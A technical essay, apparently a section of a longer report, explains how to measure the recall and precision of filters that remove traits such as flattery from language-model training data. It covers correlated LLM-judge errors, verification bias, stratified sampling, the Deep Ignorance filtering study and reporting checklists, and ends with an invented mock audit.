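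In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 language models evaluate feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognized over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Judges with this shared blind spot would often agree simply because they approve of almost everything.

Several larger studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models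 answering a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They summarize a panel of n judges by its effective size,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten small open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so their average error rate was about as variable as that of 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By this formula the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The effective size doesn't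 predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as the researchers point out, but it does show how little a second or third strong model adds as a check on the first.

Using another company's model may not help much either. Errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so when one of them disagrees with a frontier judge, the small one is usually wrong.

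Even unanimous panels can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, their answer matched the reference label 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. Some of these errors may be cases with no clear right answer, since Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that had divided the human annotators. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in any dataset.

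These results matter for any filter, such as Rosser and Lee's, that is checked against a stronger model's labels. High agreement is good evidence that the filter imitates the stronger model, but weaker evidence that it detects the trait, because both may miss the same examples.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

If graders made independent mistakes, researchers could estimate each grader's error rates from the pattern of disagreements alone. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a *latent-class* method, which treats each example's true label as unknown, to do this for medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

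The calculation can start by taking the majority vote as a guess at each label. It uses these guesses to estimate the trait's prevalence and each grader's recall and specificity. From those estimates, it computes the probability that each example has the trait, giving more weight to the graders that seem more accurate. It then repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

This can work with three graders because their votes provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, and since the frequencies of the patterns add up to 1, seven of the frequencies are independent. The seven unknowns are the three recalls, the three specificities and the prevalence. Two graders provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

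Hui and Walter solved the problem for two graders in 1980 by using two populations with different prevalences, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. For each population, the share of examples that both graders flag is

recall₁ × recall₂ × prevalence + (1 − specificity₁)(1 − specificity₂)(1 − prevalence)

and the other vote patterns have similar formulas. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests are independent once the animal's true status is known. A researcher could apply the method to a filter by using conversations from two sources. The second assumption would fail if the flattery from one source was mostly gushing and the flattery from the other was mostly faint.

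*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels from two language models, assuming that the models' errors were independent. Votes from two graders on one dataset can't determine the graders' error rates, so the results must also depend on the 400 human labels the study started from and on its built-in assumption that the graders are fairly accurate.

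The independence assumption is the main weakness, because the votes can't be used to detect a blind spot that all the graders share. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 flattering examples are overt and 3,000 are faint. Three graders each flag 95% of the overt examples but only 2% of the faint ones, the same rate at which they flag text with no flattery. Their mistakes are otherwise independent. Given enough votes, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate a prevalence of 0.7% and a recall of 95%, when the true figures are 1% and 67%. Their model would fit the votes perfectly, because the votes are independent within each of two groups, overt flattery and everything else. Adding more graders with the same blind spot would make the wrong estimates look more certain.

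Medical researchers face the same problem, because several tests may all miss a mild infection. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests and found that wrongly assuming their errors were independent gave biased estimates of recall and specificity. Treating one imperfect test as a perfect reference also caused large errors. That test detected only 65% of infections. When the other tests correctly detected infections it had missed, those results counted as false positives, which made the other tests' estimated specificity at least 10% too low. Similarly, reference labels that omit faint flattery would make a filter that catches it look imprecise.

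Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for correlated errors, even when researchers aren't sure the errors are correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) develops such models for language-model judges. These models can help when only some judges share an error, but they can't use the votes alone to detect an error that every judge makes.

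Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this limit. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100%. This is because the votes might have the same distribution for examples with and without the trait, in which case they carry no information about it. Assuming that examples with the trait get at least as many positive votes as examples without it doesn't narrow this range, because the two distributions could still be equal.

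Limits on recall and specificity narrow the range, as in the earlier prevalence example, but to establish those limits, researchers still need some labels from a source that doesn't share the graders' errors.

### When the filter and the outcome judge share a rubric

A filter can look more effective than it is if the outcome judge misses the same cases. Suppose the baseline model flatters overtly in 28% of conversations and faintly in another 12%. A filter that recognizes only overt flattery removes all of it from the training data, and the retrained model still flatters faintly in 12% of conversations but never overtly. Flattery has fallen by 70%, from 40% of conversations to 12%. But an outcome judge with the same rubric misses the faint flattery in both models, so it measures a fall from 28% to zero, a reduction of 100%.

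The judge's blind spot causes this error only because the filter has the same blind spot. If the filter had instead reduced overt and faint flattery by 70% each, the judge would have measured a fall from 28% to 8.4%, which is also a 70% reduction.

Correcting for the judge's error rate doesn't solve the problem if the researcher measures that rate only on the baseline model. The judge flags 28 of every 40 flattering conversations from the baseline model, a recall of 70%, but none from the retrained model. Dividing the retrained model's measured flattery rate of zero by 0.7 still gives zero.

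A rubric that is too broad also exaggerates the filter's effect when the filter and the judge share it. Suppose the baseline model flatters in 20% of conversations and offers honest encouragement in another 20%, and the rubric counts both as flattery. If filtering lowers flattery to 18% and encouragement to 4%, the measured rate falls from 40% to 22%, and 16 of those 18 percentage points come from lost encouragement. The measured rate has fallen by 45%, but real flattery has fallen by only 10%.

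Switching to a different judge model but keeping the same rubric gives weak protection, because leading models often make the same mistakes. It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the filter's rubric write the judge's, and to have people read a sample of the retrained model's answers that the judge passed, since any faint flattery the judge missed will be among the answers it passed. Some experiments largely avoid the problem because the trait and the behavior differ, as in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. *Countdown-Code* avoids it by using a program instead of a rubric to identify cheats.

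## How to sample and label data to measure a filter's errors

Once the rubric is settled and graders interpret it the same way, a researcher has to choose which examples to label. Labeling only the examples the filter removed, which are few and many of which have the trait, can measure precision but not recall. In the running example, the filter removed 28,800 replies. If a researcher labels a random sample of 600 of them, about 188 will be flattery, so the estimated precision is 31%, give or take 4 points. Labeling more removed replies would not measure recall, because all the flattery the filter missed is among the 971,200 replies it left in.

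*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes that validations usually report precision, and gives a case where recall mattered much more. The paper uses an AI classifier's labels to compare pay in remote and other jobs. Removing the jobs the classifier had wrongly labeled as remote changed the estimate by less than 0.01%. The remote jobs it had missed were a bigger problem because they were counted in the comparison group, and their pay differed by about 6% from that of the remote jobs it had caught. The bias therefore depended on which jobs the classifier missed as well as how many.

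### What finding nothing shows

To estimate recall, a researcher can label a random sample of the retained set. If a share p of the retained set is flattery, the chance of finding none in n sampled replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a sample of 300 replies contains no flattery, the researcher can be 95% confident that flattery makes up less than about 1% of the retained set. Statisticians call the 3/n bound the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

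For 300 replies the limit is 1%, and 1% of 971,200 is 9,712 missed examples, more than the 9,000 the filter caught.

| Retained replies labeled, none flattering | Highest plausible share | Missed examples | Lowest plausible recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 9,712 | 48% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 971 | 90% |
| 32,000 | 0.009% | 91 | 99% |

The filter in the example actually missed 1,000 flattering replies. A sample of 300 retained replies would contain no flattery 73% of the time, so a researcher who sampled only 300 would usually conclude that the filter is close to perfect. A sample of 3,000 would typically contain about three flattering replies, which would give a 95% interval for recall of 76% to 98%.

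Sampling from the whole dataset doesn't avoid the problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which tests scanners that search records of AI agents for rule violations, calculates that 100 known violations are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 points. It warns that finding that many is hard when violations are rare. Finding 100 flattering replies by random sampling would take about 10,000 labels.

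### The Deep Ignorance filters

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026) is among the most thorough filtering experiments, and its recall figures illustrate how hard it is to measure what a filter misses. The trait was text about "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning virology and related subjects that overlap with biological weapons research but are not dangerous in themselves. The behavior was correctly answering the biology questions in WMDP.

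The researchers first built a blocklist. A language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the target subjects, then kept those relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of them. To reduce wrong removals, the researchers fine-tuned a small classifier on 198,184 documents. It reviews the flagged documents and puts some of them back.

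They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final stage of 50 billion tokens with much more science in it. Their "Strong Filter" deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Their "Weak Filter" did the same in the first stage, but in the final stage it deleted only what the classifier also flagged, which was 4.96% of the documents. To keep the amount of science about the same, they replaced those documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved. They also trained models with the other two combinations of filtering methods across the two stages.

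Three other models correctly answered 405 WMDP questions from the answer options alone, so the researchers left those questions out of their multiple-choice test. A second test presents each option to the model separately and counts the most probable one as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Options not shown | Average of four general benchmarks |
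| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (Strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (Weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With the answer options hidden, all four filters reduced the model's score to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, they removed between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, since a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. General ability hardly changed. The Strong and Weak models still scored below the unfiltered one after the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens about the forbidden subject, although they could use such information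 when it was in the prompt.

These are effects of filtering, and they hold regardless of the filters' recall. The recall figures matter for the separate claim that little of the target material remained in the data.

### Where the 98% came from

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist's recall was 98.02% on a test set of scientific papers, and 98.21% after they added web documents. They conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of relevant documents. Shilov and colleagues quoted the 98% recall from these results.

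The researchers got their web labels by having Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 documents that the blocklist had already flagged. This sample excludes any document the blocklist missed, so the second figure does not show that the blocklist works on web text as well as on papers.

The paper doesn't give a separate recall for the web documents, but it follows from the published percentages and the sizes of the test sets:

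| | Papers | Papers and web documents | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents with the trait | 9,782 | 10,809 | 1,027 |
| Reported recall | 98.02% | 98.21% | |
| Of these, flagged | 9,588 | 10,615 | 1,027 |
| Documents without the trait | 12,884 | 19,521 | 6,637 |
| Reported precision | 58.28% | 44.02% | |
| Of these, flagged | 6,864 | 13,499 | 6,635 |

For example, 98.02% of 9,782 is 9,588. If those 9,588 papers are 58.28% of everything the blocklist flagged, it flagged 16,452 papers in total, and 6,864 of them lacked the trait. Because the published percentages are rounded, the wrongly flagged counts could be off by a few documents.

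So the blocklist flagged all 1,027 web documents with the trait, and essentially all 6,637 without it. By construction, its recall on web text was 100% and its specificity was about zero. The rise from 98.02% to 98.21% comes entirely from averaging in these documents. Adding more of them would have pushed the figure closer to 100% without revealing anything more about the filter.

The web labels are still useful for estimating precision. Llama labeled about 11% of the flagged web documents as having the trait. If the labeled documents were a fair sample of what the blocklist flags, the blocklist correctly removed about 9,600 of every million web documents and wrongly removed about 74,600. Its recall depends on the 915,800 documents per million that it didn't flag, none of which the researchers labeled. If one in 1,000 of them has the trait, recall is 91%. If one in 100 does, recall is 51%.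 Labeling 3,000 unflagged documents would have helped considerably to distinguish these cases, and would have added only 4% to the number of web documents that Llama labeled.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too hard. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the model's scores fell almost to chance. That argument is sensible for a safety measure, but it doesn't help support a causal claim.

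Removing almost a tenth of the data did little harm to general ability. In a summary on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues say this led them to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering. The missing labels therefore matter more, because labels on flagged documents can't detect underfiltering.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors seldom biopsy someone whose screening test was normal, so they rarely learn of cancers the test missed.

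*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found represent 50 in the full group of 400. Similarly, the 50 cancers found among patients with abnormal scans represent about 67 in the full group of 100. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

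Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a filter, it is

recall = F × p₁ / [F × p₁ + (1 − F) × p₀]

where F is again the share of the data that the filter flags, p₁ is the share of labeled flagged examples that have the trait, and p₀ is the same share among labeled unflagged examples. The precision estimate p₁ needs no correction. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, one of which is precision, stay unbiased as long as the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result.

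If nobody labels any unflagged examples, p₀ is zero divided by zero and the correction fails. *Deep Ignorance* labeled none of its unflagged web documents. No statistical method can recover p₀ in this case, because the data contain no information about it.

A handful of labels is only slightly better than none. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applies the correction to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. All three tests were negative for 221 men, only one of whom had a biopsy. The correction extends his result to the other 220. He had the biopsy because software had spotted a lesion on his scan, so he wasn't a random choice. The paper repeats others' advice to verify a random selection of people who test negative.

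Cronin and Vickers show how unstable the corrected figure is when there are few missed cases. If 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer instead of 5, the corrected recall would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. They found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

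By the rule of three, finding no cancers in 40 biopsies means that up to about 7.5% of the 400 patients with normal scans could have cancer, so recall could be as low as 69%. Bootstrapping, a common way to get a confidence interval by resampling the data, doesn't help here because if the sample has no missed cases, every resample will also have none.

The correction also assumes that having the trait doesn't affect an unflagged example's chance of being labeled, which random selection ensures. A researcher who skims the unflagged replies and labels only those that look suspicious will overestimate how much flattery the filter missed and underestimate its recall.

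### Sampling by classifier score

Labeling a simple random sample of the retained set wastes effort when the trait is rare, because nearly every label is a "no". Most classifiers give each example a score, and the flattery that a filter misses is probably concentrated just below its threshold. A researcher can divide the retained set into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each band's results by its size.

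*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling as a cheaper way for online platforms to report how much prohibited content they miss. A classifier sorts items into bands, and people label a sample from each band. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people label every sampled item. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) describes earlier studies in which stratified samples generally gave better estimates of a classifier's accuracy than random samples of the same size.

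To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels, the researcher should make the number in each band proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the band and p is the share of it that has the trait. This is *Neyman allocation*. A band gets more labels if it is large or if its examples are hard to predict. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) calls the method optimal but impractical, and the obvious difficulty is that p is what the researcher is trying to find out. A small pilot sample gives a rough value, though, and a wrong guess costs precision without adding bias.

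Suppose the 1,000 missed flattering replies are spread over three bands, and the researcher can afford 3,000 labels:

| Classifier score | Retained replies | Flattering | Labels | Replies each label stands for | Flattery the sample should contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 600 | 540 | 37 | 16 |
| Middle | 151,200 | 300 | 1,060 | 143 | 2 |
| Low | 800,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 571 | 0.2 |

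A typical sample would contain 16 flattering replies from the top band, 2 from the middle and none from the bottom. The estimated number missed is then 16 × 37 + 2 × 143 = 878, and the estimated recall is 9,000 / 9,878, or 91%.

The estimated number of missed replies has a standard error of about 350. Labeling 3,000 replies drawn at random from the retained set would give a standard error of 570, and reaching 350 that way would take about 8,000 labels. If the researcher also labels 600 removed replies to estimate how many removals were correct, the standard error of recall is roughly 3 percentage points, compared with 5 for the random sample.

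Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band, which looks cleanest. Even if none of the 1,400 replies sampled from it are flattering, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1,700 flattering replies in the band, which would put recall at 78%. Finding one flattering reply in that sample would add 571 to the estimated number of flattering replies and lower recall from 91% to 86%.

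It is tempting to skip the low band, since it uses almost half of the labels and usually turns up nothing. But if the classifier gives faint praise very low scores, that is where the faint praise will be. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) deals with the same risk in database searches, where a cheap model scores every record and an expensive one checks a sample. Its sampling method doesn't use bands. Each record's chance of selection is

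η × √score / (sum of √score over all records) + (1 − η) / m

where m is the number of records and η is a setting between 0 and 1. The first term favors high scores, and the second gives every record some chance. Without the second term, a group of relevant records with very low scores could go completely unsampled, and the estimate of recall would be wrong. As in the method that Egami and colleagues describe, each sampled record then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

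### Cheap graders first, then experts

Labeling even 3,000 examples is a lot of work for an expert. A language model can label far more, but its mistakes cause a particular problem in the retained set, where flattery is very rare.

Suppose a model with 90% recall and 99% specificity labels all 971,200 retained replies. It finds 900 of the 1,000 flattering ones and wrongly flags 9,702 others. A researcher who treats its labels as correct will conclude that the filter missed 10,602 flattering replies and has a recall of 46%, when its true recall is 90%.

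As with the Rogan-Gladen estimates, nearly all of the error comes from false positives. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), experts who review a content moderation model's false positives typically find material near the policy line, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about the rubric.

The usual remedy is two-phase labeling, in which a cheap model labels a large sample and experts label part of it. Suppose the model labels 50,000 random retained replies and flags about 546. Experts read only those 546 replies and confirm 46. Each reply in the sample represents about 19 retained replies, so the 46 represent about 890 missed examples, which again gives a recall of 91%. The standard error from random variation in the number of confirmed replies is only about 130 missed examples, much less than in the stratified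 design.

However, this estimate leaves out any flattery that the grader failed to flag. If experts read only the flagged replies, they repeat the verification bias in *Deep Ignorance*, with the grader in place of the blocklist. They should also read a random sample of the replies that the grader passed. If they read 1,000 and find no flattery, the retained set could still contain up to about 2,900 more missed examples by the rule of three, and recall could be as low as 70%. Experts should probably spend most of their time on these replies, especially if the grader and the filter are similar models that may miss the same faint praise.

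The experts' labels become the reference labels, so any disagreement among experts carries over into the estimate.

### Elusion tests and second filters

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to find documents relevant to a lawsuit. They may have millions of emails to search, and reviewers read only those that the software selects. To check what the software missed, they can run an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which is p₀ in the Begg-Greenes formula.

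Anyone who reports an elusion rate should also convert it into recall, because the same elusion rate can correspond to very different recalls. The flattery filter's elusion rate of 0.1% corresponds to 90% recall. But if only 0.1% of the original data had been flattery, a filter that deleted nothing would have had the same elusion rate and a recall of zero.

A pass-or-fail test can also be too lenient. Suppose a filter passes if a sample of 300 retained replies contains no flattery. The filter in the running example would pass 73% of the time, and one that misses half of the flattery would still pass 21% of the time.

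Another way to look for missed examples is to run a second filter over the same data. Ecologists count animals with a method called *capture-recapture*, which can also estimate a filter's recall from its overlap with a second filter. A biologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to the lake and later catches another batch. If 90% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably covered about 90% of the lake's fish. Similarly, if filter A flags 90% of the flattery that filter B finds, A's recall is probably about 90%. Both filters make false positives, so someone has to label what they flag, or a sample of it, before counting the overlap.

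The method assumes that the filters miss examples independently. The table shows what happens when they don't. In both columns, filter A catches 9,000 of the 10,000 flattering replies and filter B catches 8,000.

| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both filters catch | 7,200 | 7,800 |
| Only A catches | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Only B catches | 800 | 200 |
| Neither catches | 200 | 800 |
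| Estimated total | 10,000 | 9,231 |
| Estimated recall of A | 90% | 97.5% |

A researcher can estimate the total number of flattering replies by multiplying the numbers that two filters catch and dividing by the number that both catch. If one filter catches 9,000, the other catches 8,000, and 7,800 of these are caught by both, the estimated total is about 9,231. Together the filters caught 9,200, so the researcher estimates that they missed only 31 replies. If the filters miss many of the same replies, the true number could be 800. Filters built on language models tend to make the same mistakes, so this method will usually underestimate how many replies they missed. Pairing a language model with a keyword list might reduce the overlap, but both could easily miss faint praise.

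*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a similar error in cancer screening trials that give a second test only to people whose first test was negative. If both tests miss a patient's cancer and nobody diagnoses it during follow-up, the investigators count the patient as healthy.

A second filter can still show that recall is lower than a researcher thought. In the table's second column, B finds 200 flattering replies that A missed, so A's recall is at most 9,000 / 9,200, or 98%, whether or not the filters are independent. But if B had found nothing new, that would have been weak evidence that A's recall was high. A researcher can set a minimum for recall only by labeling a random sample of the replies that neither filter flagged.

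### Validation samples from somewhere else

All of these designs label samples of the data that the filter will sort. Many researchers instead use other text, because it is already labeled or because a language model can write as much of it as they need. Results on such text can be badly misleading. For example, the classifier that scored best on Anthropic's synthetic documents made its filter worse.

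Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately have a similar weakness. According to the teaching text *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, such studies tend to select unrealistically clear-cut cases, a problem known as spectrum bias.

Suppose the flattery filter catches 96% of gushing praise and 76% of faint praise. If 70% of the flattery in the training data is gushing, recall is 90%. A language model asked to write flattering replies might make 95% of them gushing, and the filter's recall across all those replies would be 95%. On a dataset where only 30% of the flattery is gushing, recall would be 82%. A researcher who knows the recall for each kind of flattery can reweight the figures for a new dataset, but only after labeling enough of it to estimate what share of its flattery is gushing.

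The papers in the *Deep Ignorance* test set have this weakness too. Because knowledge on the web comes in many forms, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. About three quarters of the 9,782 test documents with the trait were rewrites of the remaining quarter. For articles and lectures, they instructed the model to keep all technical terminology. A blocklist of technical terms should catch nearly all such rewrites, so they are a weak test of whether it catches text that explains the same biology in plainer words. The rewrites also add less information than their number implies, because a paper and its three rewrites tend to contain the same listed terms.

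Specificity changed even more between datasets. On the test papers, the blocklist wrongly flagged 6,864 of 12,884 documents without the trait, a specificity of 47%. On the web text used for pretraining, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so its specificity there must have been above 90%. The test papers were still a reasonable choice, because general biology papers are the hardest documents to separate from the target ones and a developer should want to know how the filter handles them. But using 47% in a Rogan-Gladen correction for the web data would give an impossible prevalence estimate.

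Synthetic and borrowed samples are useful for choosing between prompts, finding obvious failures and checking performance on kinds of text that are too rare to sample. But to estimate how much of a trait a filter has left in a dataset, a researcher needs labeled examples from that dataset, including some that the filter didn't flag.

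## What a filter audit should report

An audit should report a recall estimate based on the training data, which is the hardest part. It should also report what the filter was, how much it deleted and how the researchers tested the retrained model. Medical researchers have had a reporting checklist for diagnostic tests since 2003, and much of it applies to filters.

### The checklist

An audit should cover ten things:

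- *The rubric and its versions*, for both the filter and the outcome judge. Without the wording, readers can't tell which examples count as errors. Changes matter too. Rosser and Lee edited their outcome judge's prompt because early versions marked down the model from before fine-tuning for losing focus, which affected how different the two models looked.
- *The grader model and threshold*, and whether the researchers chose the threshold before seeing results. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of final-stage documents it deleted fell from 4.96% to 2.02%.
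- *The amount removed*, in examples and in tokens, and what replaced it. A random-removal control has to match this amount.
- *Precision and recall, with intervals and the sampling design.* A recall of 98% means little if the labeled sample contains only examples that the filter flagged.
- *How much of the trait remains, as a count and a share.* Some behaviors seem to depend on the number of examples and others on their share of the data.
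- *Agreement between labelers at the dataset's own prevalence*, since kappa on a balanced test set can be far higher.
- *Errors by subtype.* O'Brien and colleagues looked at some of the documents their filter had deleted and found a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and a page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Patterns like this suggest which control to run.
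- *Control runs*, because wrong removals and a smaller dataset can also change behavior.
- *The number of training runs per dataset.* One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the retrained model also scored like the model from before fine-tuning on every other behavior, so that run had probably just failed to produce a proper assistant.
- *The independence of the outcome judge*, meaning whether it shares a model, a rubric or source material with the filter.

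### What guidelines from medicine offer

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists what a study of a diagnostic test should report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI. Many of the items apply to filters almost unchanged. For example, a study should report a full table of test results against reference labels, and the severity of disease among the patients who had it. For a flattery filter, severity means how blatant the flattery is. A study should also report whether the people who assigned the reference labels knew the test results, since a labeler who knows that the filter flagged a reply may be quicker to see flattery in it.

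GRRAS, a 15-item guideline from 2011, covers studies of how well raters agree. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, used it to describe a set of biopsies, and suggested that reports also state where the cases came from and how the researchers defined the correct diagnosis. They oversampled two uncommon diagnoses that pathologists often get wrong, planning to adjust for this later. Three experts judged each biopsy independently, could mark it as borderline, and then discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. A filter audit could use the same procedure, but it should also publish the labels from before the discussion, because a consensus can hide the cases that the rubric doesn't settle.

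STRATOS TG4, an international group of biostatisticians, works on errors in measuring things like diet and air pollution. Its *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (2020) covers the basic theory and simple corrections. The group's survey of how researchers handle these errors, *Epidemiologic analyses with error-prone exposures* (Shaw, Deffner and colleagues, 2018), reviewed 51 studies of diet and disease. In 48, the researchers acknowledged that their measure of diet was prone to error, but only five adjusted for it. Some wrongly claimed that the error could only shrink their estimates, or that it didn't matter because their questionnaire was reliable. Shaw and colleagues recommend planning from the start to collect the data needed for a correction.

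These guidelines have gaps when applied to filters. A diagnostic test usually leaves the patient unchanged, but a filter deletes whatever it flags, so its false positives become part of the intervention being tested. The closest STARD-AI item covers adverse events from performing the test. The checklists also have no items for repeated training runs, replacement text or the number of missed examples, because diagnostic studies don't train a model on the patients a test misses. The STRATOS group's survey covers exposures that researchers measured badly, but in a filtering experiment the classifier's errors also change the exposure itself.

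A checklist also doesn't guarantee good reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD items. In another study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the lines for sample size and error analysis are blank. But *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that reporting became more complete in the years after STARD came out. For filters, it is probably best to go through the checklist before training, because some items are hard to add later. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* gives similar advice about studies of agreement.

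### A mock audit

Here is what an audit of the flattery filter might look like. All of the figures are invented.

| Item | Report (invented figures) |
| --- | --- |
| Rubric | Version 3, "praise that the user's work does not deserve"; final wording set before labeling; earlier versions attached |
| Grader and threshold | Named language model and version; deletes replies scoring 0.8 or more; threshold fixed before retraining |
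| Amount removed | 28,800 of 1,000,000 replies (2.9%), containing 3.4% of tokens; no replacement |
| Labels | People labeled 600 random removed replies and 3,000 retained ones, sampled by score band, without seeing the filter's decisions |
| Precision | 31% (95% interval 28–35%) |
| Recall | 91% (plausible range 78–96%) |
| Flattery remaining | About 900 replies (400 to 2,600), or 0.09% of the retained set |
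| Agreement, weighted to the full dataset | Two labelers: 99.6% overall, 87% on removed replies, kappa 0.81 |
| Missed flattery by subtype | Recall about 96% for gushing praise and 80% for faint praise; the second figure rests on 10 missed replies |
| Wrong removals by subtype | Of 412 in the sample, 250 were warm and honest, 100 quoted flattery in order to criticize it, and 62 were other kinds |
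| Training runs | Five per dataset |
| Flattery in test conversations | Original data 40%; filtered 20%; random removal 39%; filtered data with wrong removals put back 26% |
| Outcome judge | Another company's model, with a rubric by someone who had not seen the filter's; people read 200 answers it had passed from each of the original and filtered models and found 4 and 6 flattering |

The low end of the recall range allows for the possibility that the lowest score band contains some flattery, even though the researchers found none in the 1,400 replies they labeled there. To restore the wrongly removed replies, they had to sort all 28,800 deleted replies. Suppose they used a second language model to do this and checked its accuracy against the 600 human labels.

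Putting the wrongly removed replies back in shrinks the drop from 40% to 20% by about 6 points. Faint praise also survives the filter much more often than gushing praise, so a model could learn faint praise from the remaining data.

### Matching claims to evidence

A filtering experiment can support three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

1. *This filter changed the behavior.* The researcher needs to describe the filter exactly, train both models in the same way, and repeat the training enough times to rule out chance. A random-removal control is also necessary to show that the filter's choice of examples mattered. The claim doesn't depend on recall or on what the rubric means.
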